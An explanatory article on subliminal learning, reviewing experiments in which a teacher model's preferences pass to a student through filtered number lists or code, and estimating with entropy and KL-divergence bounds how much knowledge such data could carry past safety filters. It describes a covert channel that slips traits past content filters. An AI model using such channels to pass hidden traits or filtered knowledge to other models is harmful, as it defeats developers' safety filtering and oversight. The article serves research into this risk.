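# How much knowledge can a model's number sequences and code carry to another model?

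## How can number sequences or code pass anything from one model to another?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through training data that don't mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a second model named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before.

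A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", for example, the token "Paris" might get 0.95, with thousands of other tokens sharing the remainder. To produce writing, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draws are.

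Training uses the same probabilities. At each position in a training text, the program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise that probability. Pretraining does this over an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. The base model is the model that a fine-tuning run starts from, even if it has already had some training as a chat assistant.

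Many experiments on subliminal learning use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the method as W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where W₀ is an original weight matrix, A and B are thin matrices that training adjusts, r is the rank (the narrow dimension that A and B share), and α scales the addition. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

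Distillation means fine-tuning one model, the student, on examples written by another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it, mostly to give a small, cheap model some of a large model's ability. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, cite the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families as examples, along with DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning output was used to train smaller Qwen and Llama models.

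### The number-sequence experiment

The standard experiment is a distillation (training a student model on a teacher model's output) in which that output ought to be useless. Nief and colleagues, who follow Cloud's design closely, give the teacher a system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) saying that it loves a certain animal and should let that love influence every answer. They then ask it to extend a short list of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489 and 550. They discard any answer that contains something other than three-digit numbers and separators, or that breaks the requested format. Carrier data is output like this, produced on a task unrelated to whatever might pass to the student.

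*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's filter removed between 23% and 38% of the teacher's answers, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The student begins as a fresh copy of the base model and never sees the instruction about the animal. After fine-tuning the student, the experimenters ask for its favourite animal in many wordings. Nief and colleagues use 50 questions and collect 100 answers to each. "Preference" here means only how often the animal appears in the answers.

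With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, Nief and colleagues found that the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when they trained the student with LoRA at rank 32. The effect depended heavily on the rank and the animal, though. The share for wolves reached only 20.8% at rank 8 and fell to 1% at rank 2, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank they tried. Vo and colleagues tested a preference for owls on the same Qwen model, but they fine-tuned their teachers on 90 short examples about owls instead of using a system prompt. The first students trained on those teachers' numbers mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, compared with none of 300 answers from the model before fine-tuning. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because Vo and colleagues picked two of their three teachers for the unusually large share of their output that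 survived the filter.

Experimenters train a control student on numbers from a base model with no added preference, to check whether fine-tuning on any numbers would change a model's favourite animal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, count only the difference between the control and the treated student as transfer. Their controls lost about as much general language ability as the treated students did, but did not acquire the animal preference.

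Cloud and colleagues passed traits through computer code and reasoning traces as well as numbers, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working a model writes before an answer. Code and reasoning have meanings of their own, so a filter has more to inspect, but the filtered text is still about something other than the trait.

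The teacher uses the same weights for digits and for animals, so an instruction to love owls changes the numbers computed inside the model, which also changes the probabilities of digits. This doesn't require a secret code in which 412 stands for "owl". Suppose (the figures are invented) that the base model follows a certain comma with a 4 in 11% of cases and the teacher with the owl instruction does so in 12%. No one could notice the difference from a single list, but over 10,000 lists it becomes a regularity of the kind that fine-tuning is designed to pick up.

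Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical argument for why a student that copies the teacher's digits should also acquire its preference for owls. As Tang and colleagues summarise it, if teacher and student start from the same initial weights, then under suitable conditions each step of training on the teacher's output moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change from those weights, almost regardless of what the output is about. In a copy of the same model, the adjustment that best reproduces the teacher's unusual digits overlaps with the one that produced the preference for owls. Blank and colleagues trace most of the effect to a single steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations.

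The argument depends on teacher and student sharing a starting point, and transfer is strongest when both derive from the same base model. In Cloud's experiments, a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues have since measured transfer between models with different bases, though it was weaker.

### Why filtered knowledge is the worry

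A fondness for owls is harmless, but transfer between models becomes a concern when a safety measure depends on keeping a model ignorant. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most leading laboratories filter their pretraining data to some extent for safety, because removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, where a clever prompt or a little further fine-tuning can bring it out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested filtering by pretraining pairs of models from scratch, one on a full corpus and one on a corpus from which a classifier had removed harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

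*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest public account of such a filter. Their software first scanned every document for terms on a blocklist. One version removed any document with two or more of those terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, used for the later part of training, had a small classifier check the flagged documents before removing any. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text, then attacked them by fine-tuning on text about the subject they had filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. *DETER*, by Glarou and Jaggi (2026), likewise contrasts filtering with unlearning after pretraining, which further training can rapidly undo. However, the filtered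 models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

Distillation might open another gap in data filtering. A developer who has carefully filtered a pretraining corpus may later train the model on output from a teacher that was trained on unfiltered data. If that output is a list of three-digit numbers, it contains no hazardous words for a blocklist to match and no hazardous meaning for a classifier to detect. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) notes that practitioners already train on the outputs of strong competing models, and raises the question of how much of the teacher's original training data is passed on with them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that filtered its pretraining corpus and then used distillation to merge the abilities of two teachers into the model. That filter dealt with personal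 data and sexual content, however, and the report leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

The experiments don't closely match this worry. Subliminal learning is strongest between copies of one base model, but a student that never read the hazardous text and a teacher that read it in pretraining have different base models. To match the owl experiment's favourable conditions, the teacher would have to start from the filtered model and acquire the knowledge later, by fine-tuning. That could happen if, for instance, one team gave a filtered model specialist training and another team used its output as ordinary data. This route covers fewer cases than the phrase "training on another model's outputs".

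What has to pass from teacher to student also depends on what the student's earlier training covered. The base model was already trained on a great deal of text about owls and can answer questions about favourites, so fine-tuning on numbers only has to make an available answer more likely. Suppose instead that the teacher has memorised a 300-page manual on repairing mechanical watches, and the student was trained on nothing about the subject. Before the student could repair a watch, something would have to supply the order in which the parts come out, the name of each tool and the amount of oil on each pivot. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, observe that earlier work had shown transfer only for a limited set of simple traits, all of which a prompt or a steering vector could also bring out, and they report some first transfers of skills and conditional behaviour.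 The question remains whether number sequences that can carry a preference could also carry the contents of a manual.

### Counting in bits

This is partly a question of how much information passes, which information theory measures in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. In general, learning that an event with probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer events are more informative.

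Entropy is the average of that quantity over all possible outcomes: H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)). One roll of a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits per flip because its result is usually predictable. On average, no encoding scheme can store more bits in a random source's output than the output's entropy.

Data can have high entropy and still carry no information about a particular subject. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Learning that a fair die shows an even number cuts the uncertainty about its face from 2.58 bits to 1.58, which is one bit of information. A thousand flips of a fair coin have 1,000 bits of entropy but no mutual information with a watch-repair manual.

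The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), is the average evidence per observation for probability distribution P over Q when P is the true source. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, compared with a fair one, it is about 0.029 bits per flip. About 340 flips therefore give 10 bits, enough on average to favour the biased coin by about a thousand to one. If P is the teacher and Q is the base model, the distinguishing information in a set of carrier data is, on average, the number of tokens times the KL divergence per token. This can be a tiny fraction of the entropy of the same tokens.

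### One roll of the die, or the odds on every face

Distillation comes in two forms, and much of the evidence depends on which one an experiment used. In the owl experiment, the student trains on sampled tokens, or hard labels, which are the tokens the teacher wrote, with no record of how likely the alternatives were. In the other form, the student trains on full probabilities, or soft labels, which give the teacher's probability at each position for every possible next token, or for the most likely few. The models that Tang and colleagues used have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so a complete soft label for one position contains 50,304 probabilities, while a hard label is a single token.

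Hard labels and soft labels can both pull the student towards the teacher's distribution. With hard labels, the penalty at each position is log₂(1/p), where p is the student's probability for the token the teacher wrote. Averaged over the teacher's random draws, this equals the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change, plus the KL divergence from teacher to student. Soft-label training can reduce that divergence directly. Hard labels are noisier because each is a single random draw, so the student needs many of them to estimate probabilities that soft labels state outright, just as it takes hundreds of flips to estimate a coin's bias. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed in fewer training steps with soft labels, and that a few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 gave.

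Soft labels can also get past a filter in a way that hard labels cannot, because the student trains directly on the teacher's probabilities for the next word. A text may mention no animals while the teacher still gives "bear" a raised probability at position after position. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison between teacher and student, transfer dropped sharply, though some remained. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows that soft labels can also give a student information about items that the teacher memorised but that were absent from the student's own training set.

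A developer who runs both models can compute full token probabilities. Someone who downloads a file of another model's numbers or code has only the sampled tokens, which is why Mansurov and colleagues call sampled tokens the weaker but more realistic channel. A skill that passes between models through full probabilities may therefore not pass through sampled tokens.

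## How many bits can sampled numbers and code hold?

A list of ten numbers from 0 to 999 can take 1000¹⁰ different values, so it can hold at most 10 × log₂(1000), or 99.7 bits. The standard experiment trains its student on 10,000 lists, and Tang and colleagues cap each list at ten numbers. At that length the whole dataset has an entropy ceiling of

10,000 × 10 × log₂(1000) ≈ 997,000 bits,

or about 125 kilobytes. The entropy ceiling is the most that the sampled tokens could hold under any code. A model's output reaches it only if every number is equally likely, whatever came before.

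Converting that ceiling to English text makes its size easier to judge. A language model can compress text, because text it predicts well takes few bits to store. *Llamazip* (2025) reports an average of 2.07 bits per character for its own compressor and cites 0.84 for an earlier one, LLMZip, on a document that was probably not in the model's training data. At those rates, a million bits hold between 480,000 and 1.2 million characters, or roughly 80,000 to 200,000 words. That is a book or two, enough for the 300-page watch-repair manual. So the ceiling alone doesn't rule out number lists carrying a body of knowledge.

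### What models write when they write numbers

Language models are poor random number generators. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random integer between 1 and 30 and computed the probability of each possible answer. This meant scoring each spelling of each integer token by token, then multiplying by the probability that the model would stop there. A perfectly even choice has an entropy of 4.91 bits. Ansari also compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, and all 15 chose less evenly after tuning. The table shows four of these pairs, with entropy converted to bits.

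| Model | Entropy before instruction tuning | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.85 bits | 2.12 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.85 bits | 2.70 bits |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.83 bits | under 0.01 bits |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4.82 bits | 4.61 bits |

The tuned Gemma model answers 17 with a probability of 0.9996. Tuned models also almost never give the first or last number in the range, and when the range is 1 to 100, they almost never give a multiple of ten.

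*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that chat models spread their choices much more evenly when they write a sequence of numbers than when they give a single number per answer, though they rarely repeat a number within a sequence. Ten draws from that experiment's range of 0 to 10 can hold up to about 35 bits, and never repeating a number would reduce that by about 9 bits. With a thousand numbers to choose from, the reduction would be less than a tenth of a bit.

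Blank and colleagues took number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher whose system prompt told it to love cats, then scored the lists with the same model and prompt. The loss, which is the penalty used in training, averaged 0.586 per token. Training software normally computes loss with natural logarithms, and if that is the case here, the figure equals 0.85 bits per token. Because the scoring model with that prompt is the teacher itself, its average loss estimates the entropy of the teacher's output. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures the information in a text in the same way. It relies on arithmetic coding, which compresses a text to almost exactly its total loss in bits.

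Qwen's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so ten three-digit numbers take 30 tokens, and the commas, spaces and end marker bring each list to about 50. The 10,000 lists therefore contain 300,000 digit tokens, or 500,000 tokens in total. At 0.85 bits per token, that is 250,000 to 420,000 bits. The higher figure is probably more accurate, since the average loss appears to include the separators. Ansari found that the same model kept 43% of the maximum entropy, which would give 430,000 bits here. The tasks differ, so the two estimates are this close partly by chance, but both are less than half of the ceiling.

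Some lists are also much shorter than ten numbers. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned small Pythia models as teachers on preference examples that ended with an end-of-text marker, and many of the teachers then ended their number lists early. One group of teachers with a preference for dogs averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 numbers per list. Even if those numbers were perfectly random, 10,000 such lists could hold only about 120,000 bits. Students trained on them gave "dog" an average probability of 73% on preference prompts, against 1% for control students, so a preference can evidently be passed on in a small fraction of a million bits.

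### Code has fewer bits per token but more tokens

In a program, earlier code largely determines much of what follows. After an opening bracket and an argument, the next token may be almost certain, and a block that has begun must end. *EARL* (2025) measured entropy over more than 210,000 tokens of model-written hardware code. Tokens such as "end" and "endmodule" had close to zero entropy, while the uncertainty was concentrated where the code determines what the circuit does and when. English is also predictable in places, though less so than code. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that some next tokens become almost certain as a model sees more of the text.

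*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) measured entropy directly in programs for graphics processors. It recorded the full next-token distribution at every position while two models wrote seven standard operations, such as matrix multiplication, in six programming languages. For CUDA, the most familiar of these languages, mean entropy per token was 0.058 with gpt-oss-120b and 0.101 with Qwen3-Coder-Next. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they equal 0.08 and 0.15 bits. The highest value for any operation and language was about 0.35 bits.

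These programs are probably more predictable than most, because they perform textbook operations and the models kept reusing the same settings. In a separate test on matrix multiplication, three settings accounted for up to 78% of the programs. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) measured ordinary Python with an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it. With variable names replaced by placeholders, code by three language models averaged 0.75 to 0.82 bits per token, and human code averaged 0.95. These figures are probably too high for the code's structure, because an n-gram model misses regularities that a language model can use. However, they also exclude any information the variable names held. *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking* (2026) shows how much a better predictor can help. Its language-model compressors shrank source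 code 1.9 to 3.3 times further than zstd, a standard compression program. That advantage was larger than others had found on English.

A code dataset of 10,000 files with 500 tokens each (an assumed length, about 50 lines of code) has five million tokens. It would hold between 420,000 and 730,000 bits at the CUDA entropies, and four million at 0.8 bits per token. At the CUDA entropies, each file would hold 42 to 73 bits, about as much as a list of ten numbers or somewhat more. Rigid syntax limits the bits per token in code, but the greater length of the files makes up for this, and a large code dataset may hold several times as much as the numbers do.

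### Most of the entropy is sampling noise

All of these figures overstate what an ordinary teacher passes on. A sender could fill the available space with a message only by choosing tokens deliberately, and the reader would need to know the encoding. The teacher in these experiments draws its tokens at random.

Let T be the teacher and X the data it writes. The mutual information between them is

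I(T;X) = H(X) − H(X|T).

The second term, H(X|T), is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew every weight of the teacher. It comes from the random draws, and the 0.85 bits per token in Blank's experiment is an estimate of this term. Running the same teacher again with a new random seed would produce different lists, even though its weights had not changed. The 250,000 to 420,000 bits of measured entropy must therefore be subtracted from H(X), and only the remainder is information about the teacher.

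Tang and colleagues have evidence that entropy is the wrong quantity to count. They built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies, and these lists passed on a good part of the preference. They then shuffled the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, which changed the most common number but kept the entropy the same. Transfer fell nearly to the level of the controls in five of six comparisons. Across eleven Pythia models, transfer was stronger where the teacher's first numbers had lower entropy (a rank correlation of −0.77), which would be unexpected if a lack of capacity in the data were limiting transfer.

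### A tighter limit from the KL divergence

A better limit compares the teacher's lists with the base model's. If both had exactly the same distribution, nobody could learn anything from the teacher's lists about how the two models differ. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are.

Let P be the teacher's distribution over the whole dataset and Q the base model's. The distinguishing information in the data is, on average, D(P‖Q). Both models build up their text one token at a time, so P(x) and Q(x) are products, and the logarithm in the KL divergence turns them into sums. The result is the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) sets out. In this case it gives

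D(P‖Q) = n × κ,

where n is the number of tokens and κ is the mean KL divergence per token, averaged over the contexts that the teacher produces. The teacher writes each list independently, so the same sum runs across all 10,000 of them.

That is an amount of evidence. To turn it into a limit on information, suppose there are many possible teachers, each fine-tuned from the same base model on a different watch-repair manual, and someone picks one at random. Write P_T for the chosen teacher's distribution and P̄ for the average over all the possible teachers. Then

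average of D(P_T‖Q) = I(T;X) + D(P̄‖Q).

KL divergence is never negative, so I(T;X) is at most the left-hand side. The data therefore contain at most n × κ bits of information about the teacher, with κ averaged over the possible teachers.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for teachers with a system prompt. Each list is scored by how much more probable it is with the biased prompt than with neutral ones. The average score on the biased teacher's own lists equals the average KL divergence from the neutral prompts, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the numbers at all, although a single list can still have a negative score.

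If κ is 0.01 bits, for example, the limit over 300,000 tokens is 3,000 bits, which is 375 bytes or about a page of English. That is 0.3% of the entropy ceiling.

The only measured value is twenty times the one in the illustration. When Blank and colleagues scored the cat teacher's lists without the system prompt, the loss rose from 0.586 to 0.727 per token. The difference of 0.141 estimates the KL divergence between the cat teacher and the base model, and equals 0.20 bits per token if the losses are in natural logarithms. That allows 61,000 bits over 300,000 tokens and about 100,000 over 500,000. At one bit per character, this is between 10,000 and 17,000 words of English, or a long chapter or two. The KL limit is around a tenth of the entropy ceiling or less, but it doesn't by itself settle how much knowledge the lists can carry.

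The measured gap probably overstates the effect of a preference alone, because Blank and colleagues compared a prompt about cats with no prompt at all. The gap therefore includes whatever effect any system prompt would have on a list of numbers. The researchers expected the steering vectors for different traits to overlap for this sort of reason, and subtracted the shared part before comparing traits. They also added the cat vector to the base model's activations, without any prompt, at the single position where the answer begins. This lowered the loss by 0.045, about a third of the gap. That one direction accounts for between 19,000 and 32,000 bits of the total.

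For code, κ has to be guessed. In the number lists, it was about a quarter of the entropy per token. If the same ratio held for code at the CUDA entropies, which is not guaranteed, κ would be between 0.02 and 0.035 bits, and five million tokens could hold 100,000 to 175,000 bits.

A teacher fine-tuned on a manual could have a very different κ from a teacher prompted about cats. Blank and colleagues prompted their teacher to let its love of cats affect its answers, including numbers. Fine-tuning on a manual includes no such instruction. They also fine-tuned another teacher on 400 questions and answers that favoured cats. Its students named cats in 19.2% of answers after nine passes through the data, compared with 67.7% for students of the prompted teacher. This suggests that a trait in the weights may affect the numbers less than a prompt does, though the experiment measured behaviour, not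 κ.

### Only part of the difference concerns the knowledge

The teacher differs from the base model in many ways at once, and n × κ counts all of them. Tang's fine-tuned teachers are a clear example. The base model ended its number list before the length limit in 3.9% of cases, while the typical teacher did so in 99.5%. Taken alone, that one habit gives a KL divergence of

0.995 × log₂(0.995/0.039) + 0.005 × log₂(0.005/0.961) ≈ 4.6 bits

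per list, or 46,000 bits over 10,000 lists. All of it is evidence that someone fine-tuned the model on short answers. Anyone who took the total KL divergence as a measure of how much the lists reveal about dogs would be badly misled. The same would be true of a teacher fine-tuned on a watch-repair manual: its lists might reveal that someone had fine-tuned it on long technical prose, and nothing about the order in which the parts come out.

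Evidence for different preferences can also overlap. Liu and colleagues calculate how strongly data from one biased teacher would support a different preference by taking that teacher's KL divergence from the neutral model and subtracting its KL divergence from a teacher with the other preference. If an owl teacher and a cat teacher write similar numbers, most of the evidence in the owl teacher's lists supports either animal, and only the rest favors the owl over the cat.

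Much of the evidence is also repetitive. The coin that lands heads 60% of the time gave 10 bits of evidence in 340 flips, and 34,000 flips would give about 1,000 bits. But whether the coin is that one or a fair one is a one-bit question, so further flips only make the observer surer of the answer. An observer can learn more bits about a quantity that can take any value, such as a coin's exact bias, but the number grows slowly. Making n observations fixes the quantity to within about 1/√n of its range, which is worth ½ log₂ n bits, or about nine bits for 300,000 tokens.

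The number of separate quantities that the teacher's data can reveal therefore matters more than the total KL divergence. Liu and colleagues measured something close to this number. They tabulated the log-probability of each sample under many system prompts, removed the part that neutral prompts had in common, and measured how many dimensions the rest occupied. Three dimensions captured 72.5% to 90.3% of the variation, and five captured 84.9% to 95.1%. If a teacher differed from the base model along only five dimensions, 300,000 tokens would reveal a few dozen bits about it, instead of 61,000. But these prompts were about animals and malicious behaviour. A teacher that had memorised a long text might differ along many more dimensions, and by less along each.

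### No training method can add what the data lack

The student learns about the teacher only through the data, which means that information about the manual has to pass along a chain. The manual M shapes the teacher T, the teacher writes the data X, and training turns the data into a student S. The data-processing inequality states that no step in such a chain can increase the information about its beginning:

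I(M;S) ≤ I(M;X) ≤ I(T;X) ≤ n × κ.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* gives the matching result for KL divergence, which fits these experiments closely. If one student trains on the teacher's lists and a control student trains on the base model's lists by the same procedure, the two students cannot be easier to tell apart than the two datasets. Morris and colleagues similarly define memorisation as the mutual information between a dataset and the model trained on it.

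The limit holds for any optimiser, any size of student and any number of passes through the data. Ten passes through the same lists may help the student learn more of what they contain, but each token still counts only once towards n. In practice training loses some of the information, so the student will fall short of the limit.

The chain also includes a filter, which in Cloud's original experiment removed 23% to 38% of the teacher's answers, so 10,000 accepted lists came from roughly 13,000 to 16,000 raw ones. A filter that looks only at the text cannot add information about the teacher, but it can keep the more informative lists. It is therefore safer to base the limit on the tokens in the raw lists, which raises it by up to 60%.

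X here means sampled tokens, so this limit doesn't apply to a student that trains on full probabilities, which have no sampling noise. The inequality also assumes that the student starts with no information about the manual. If its earlier training included the manual, or most of what is in it, a few bits could be enough to bring out a large body of knowledge that was already there.

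## Which parts of the numbers and code carry the signal?

The cat teacher's lists differed from the base model's by about 0.20 bits per token, but this average doesn't show where in a list they differ. The teacher might write certain numbers more often. Its choices might also depend on the prompt and on earlier numbers, or differ from the base model's at only a few positions. If the only difference is how often it writes each number, its lists can carry no more information about the teacher than a table of those frequencies.

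### Numbers entangled with animals

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that particular numbers carry the preference. A language model computes each token's probability by comparing its final internal vector with a stored output vector for that token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but the vectors have only thousands of dimensions, so the output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Raising the probability of one token therefore also raises that of some unrelated tokens, which the paper calls entangled with it. On this account, an instruction to love owls slightly raises the probability of "owl" even in the middle of a number list, which makes the numbers entangled with "owl" more common. A student that learns to write those numbers more often then becomes more likely to say "owl".

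To find entangled numbers, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and checked which numbers it was most likely to answer with. One was 087. They then told the model to love 087 and asked the same question, and "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most likely answers. Telling the model to love 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. This prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for seven. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in that animal's training lists than in other animals' lists.

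The prompting test is indirect. In comments on *It's Owl in the Numbers* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that 087 appears in the prompt and "owl" only later, so the test doesn't show that their output vectors overlap. Another noted that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a shortage of dimensions needn't cause much overlap. Qwen splits 087 into three tokens, so the number has no single output vector. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) reports that measurements of entanglement differ between a model that stores a number as a single token and one that splits it.

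*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a more direct test. The experimenters gave a teacher a favourite digit and trained students on its number sequences, but left that digit out of the training loss. Some of the preference still passed through tokens with output vectors similar to the digit's, mostly other numbers. The effect was small. Even a control student trained openly on the favourite digit gave it a probability of only 0.07 to 0.23, and the experimenters don't claim that entanglement is the main carrier of preferences.

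The clearest evidence that transfer doesn't depend only on entangled tokens is an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, which Blank and colleagues recount. Students trained only on tokens that were not entangled with the target animal still picked up the preference. Zur and colleagues had a similar result. When they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, which should exclude most entangled numbers, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that either some entangled numbers are more probable than they had expected or other mechanisms contribute.

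### The few positions where teachers disagree

Schrodi and colleagues proposed a different carrier, divergence tokens, which are the tokens where a teacher with another preference would have generated something else. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Several teachers with different favourite animals continue the same lists, each always generating its most probable token. The resulting datasets differ only at scattered positions, which mark the divergence tokens. Masking these tokens suppressed most of the transfer.

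Weckbecker and colleagues tested this again with Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and OLMo-3-7B, with five favourite animals among the teachers for each model. Divergence tokens made up about 10% of the data. The researchers trained some students only on these tokens and others only on the remaining tokens. In most cases, the two groups differed more than they did when the tokens were split using any rival ranking method.

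One rival method, EK-FAC, uses gradients to estimate how far each training token pushes the student towards the target animal. For a Qwen student and a preference for dogs, the top-ranked tenth of tokens produced the same effect as the entire dataset but contained only 20% of the divergence tokens. Further tests indicated that these divergence tokens produced most of the effect, except in OLMo, where the method found a different signal. So even among the divergence tokens, most may be unnecessary.

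A signal concentrated in a tenth of the tokens doesn't lower the limit from the KL divergence, because that limit is based on an average over all tokens. If the cat teacher's 0.20 bits per token came entirely from one token in ten, each of those tokens would contribute 2 bits and the rest nothing. The total over 300,000 tokens would still be about 61,000 bits.

Entanglement and divergence tokens are also compatible. An owl teacher might write 087 at a position where a cat teacher would write something else, which would make 087 both entangled and divergent. The two accounts differ on whether a number has its effect wherever it appears or only in the right context.

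### Shuffled and redrawn numbers

Two groups concluded that the signal lies mainly in the structure of the number sequences rather than in the individual numbers. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's lists, so each number appeared as often as before but no longer in its original order or after its original prompt. Transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma.

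Tang and colleagues got a different result in small base models with no instruction tuning when they used artificial lists drawn from a teacher's number frequencies. They took the frequencies from the first number in each of the teacher's 10,000 lists, then used random draws from them to replace every number in lists written by the untuned base model. The new numbers could not depend on the prompt or on one another. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, students trained on the redrawn lists acquired 40% to 92% of the preference that the teacher's own lists produced. In four OLMo-1B models, tested with a preference for elephants, the share was only 5% to 36%.

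The Pythia figures overstate how much of the signal the frequencies carry, because students trained on redrawn lists saw many more numbers. The redrawn lists had about ten numbers each, while the teachers' own lists mostly had one. When Tang and colleagues cut the redrawn lists to one number, the share for dogs in the original Pythia-160M fell from 62% to 29%. At two earlier points in that model's pretraining, one-number lists kept about 60%. Lists of one redrawn number followed by nine from the base model passed on less of the signal than the redrawn number alone.

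Most of these short lists contain only one number, so the rest of their signal cannot be in the order of the numbers. It probably lies in how that one number depends on the prompt, which contained 10 to 20 random example numbers. When Tang and colleagues removed the examples from the students' prompts but kept the teacher's numbers, transfer fell by about half. The examples could not contain the preference themselves, since they were random and the control students had the same ones, but they provided the context in which the teacher's choices were informative.

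No experiment has yet explained why instruction-tuned models behave so differently. List length may partly explain it. Twelve Pythia teachers that wrote between 1.5 and 5 numbers per list kept only 11% of their transfer on average after redrawing, and instruction-tuned teachers usually write longer lists than that. But the OLMo teachers with strong transfer lost most of it even though they mostly wrote a single number. The models also differ in size and training. The manipulations differ too, but this makes the contrast more surprising, because shuffling keeps the frequencies of all the numbers and Tang's method keeps only those of the first.

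### What a table of frequencies can hold

For students trained on redrawn lists, there is a much tighter limit than the KL divergence gives. Everything such a student learns about the teacher's preference comes from a histogram of 1,000 numbers. The frequencies must add up to one, so 999 of them are free to vary. If 10,000 observations fix each free value to about ½ log₂(10,000) bits, the histogram holds about

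(999/2) × log₂(10,000) ≈ 6,600 bits.

At one bit per character, that is enough to encode about 1,100 words of English, or two pages of the watch-repair manual. It is about a ninth of the KL limit for the cat teacher's lists.

Even 6,600 bits is an overestimate, because each number appears only ten times on average, which is too few to measure its frequency precisely. There are about 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible histograms of 10,000 draws over 1,000 numbers, so one histogram can hold at most about 4,800 bits. Drawing ten numbers per list from the same histogram gives the student more samples but no more information about the teacher.

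So in Pythia, a few thousand bits are enough to carry much of a preference, and far fewer may be needed. The limit doesn't apply to a teacher whose choices depend on context. If each number depended on the one before it, the table would need 1,000 rows with 999 free values each, or nearly a million values. The 100,000 numbers in a standard dataset could not determine them all, and the KL divergence would again be the tightest limit available. Knowledge much larger than a few thousand bits would have to be carried by this dependence on context. Most of the preference signal in OLMo and the instruction-tuned models also seems to be carried this way.

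### Choosing which random numbers to train on

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher. They took 19,990 prompts asking for more numbers and filled the replies with uniformly random integers from 0 to 999. They trained a first student on all of these replies and estimated how far each number had pushed that student towards a chosen animal. They then trained a new student on the same replies with some of the numbers masked.

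With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, masking the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants raised the share of answers naming the elephant from 17% to 80%. The same method raised cats from 2% to 54% and wolves from 4% to 45%, but snakes and some other rarely chosen animals reached only 6% to 8%. Masking the numbers that pushed towards an animal reduced its share almost to zero, while masking numbers at random had almost no effect.

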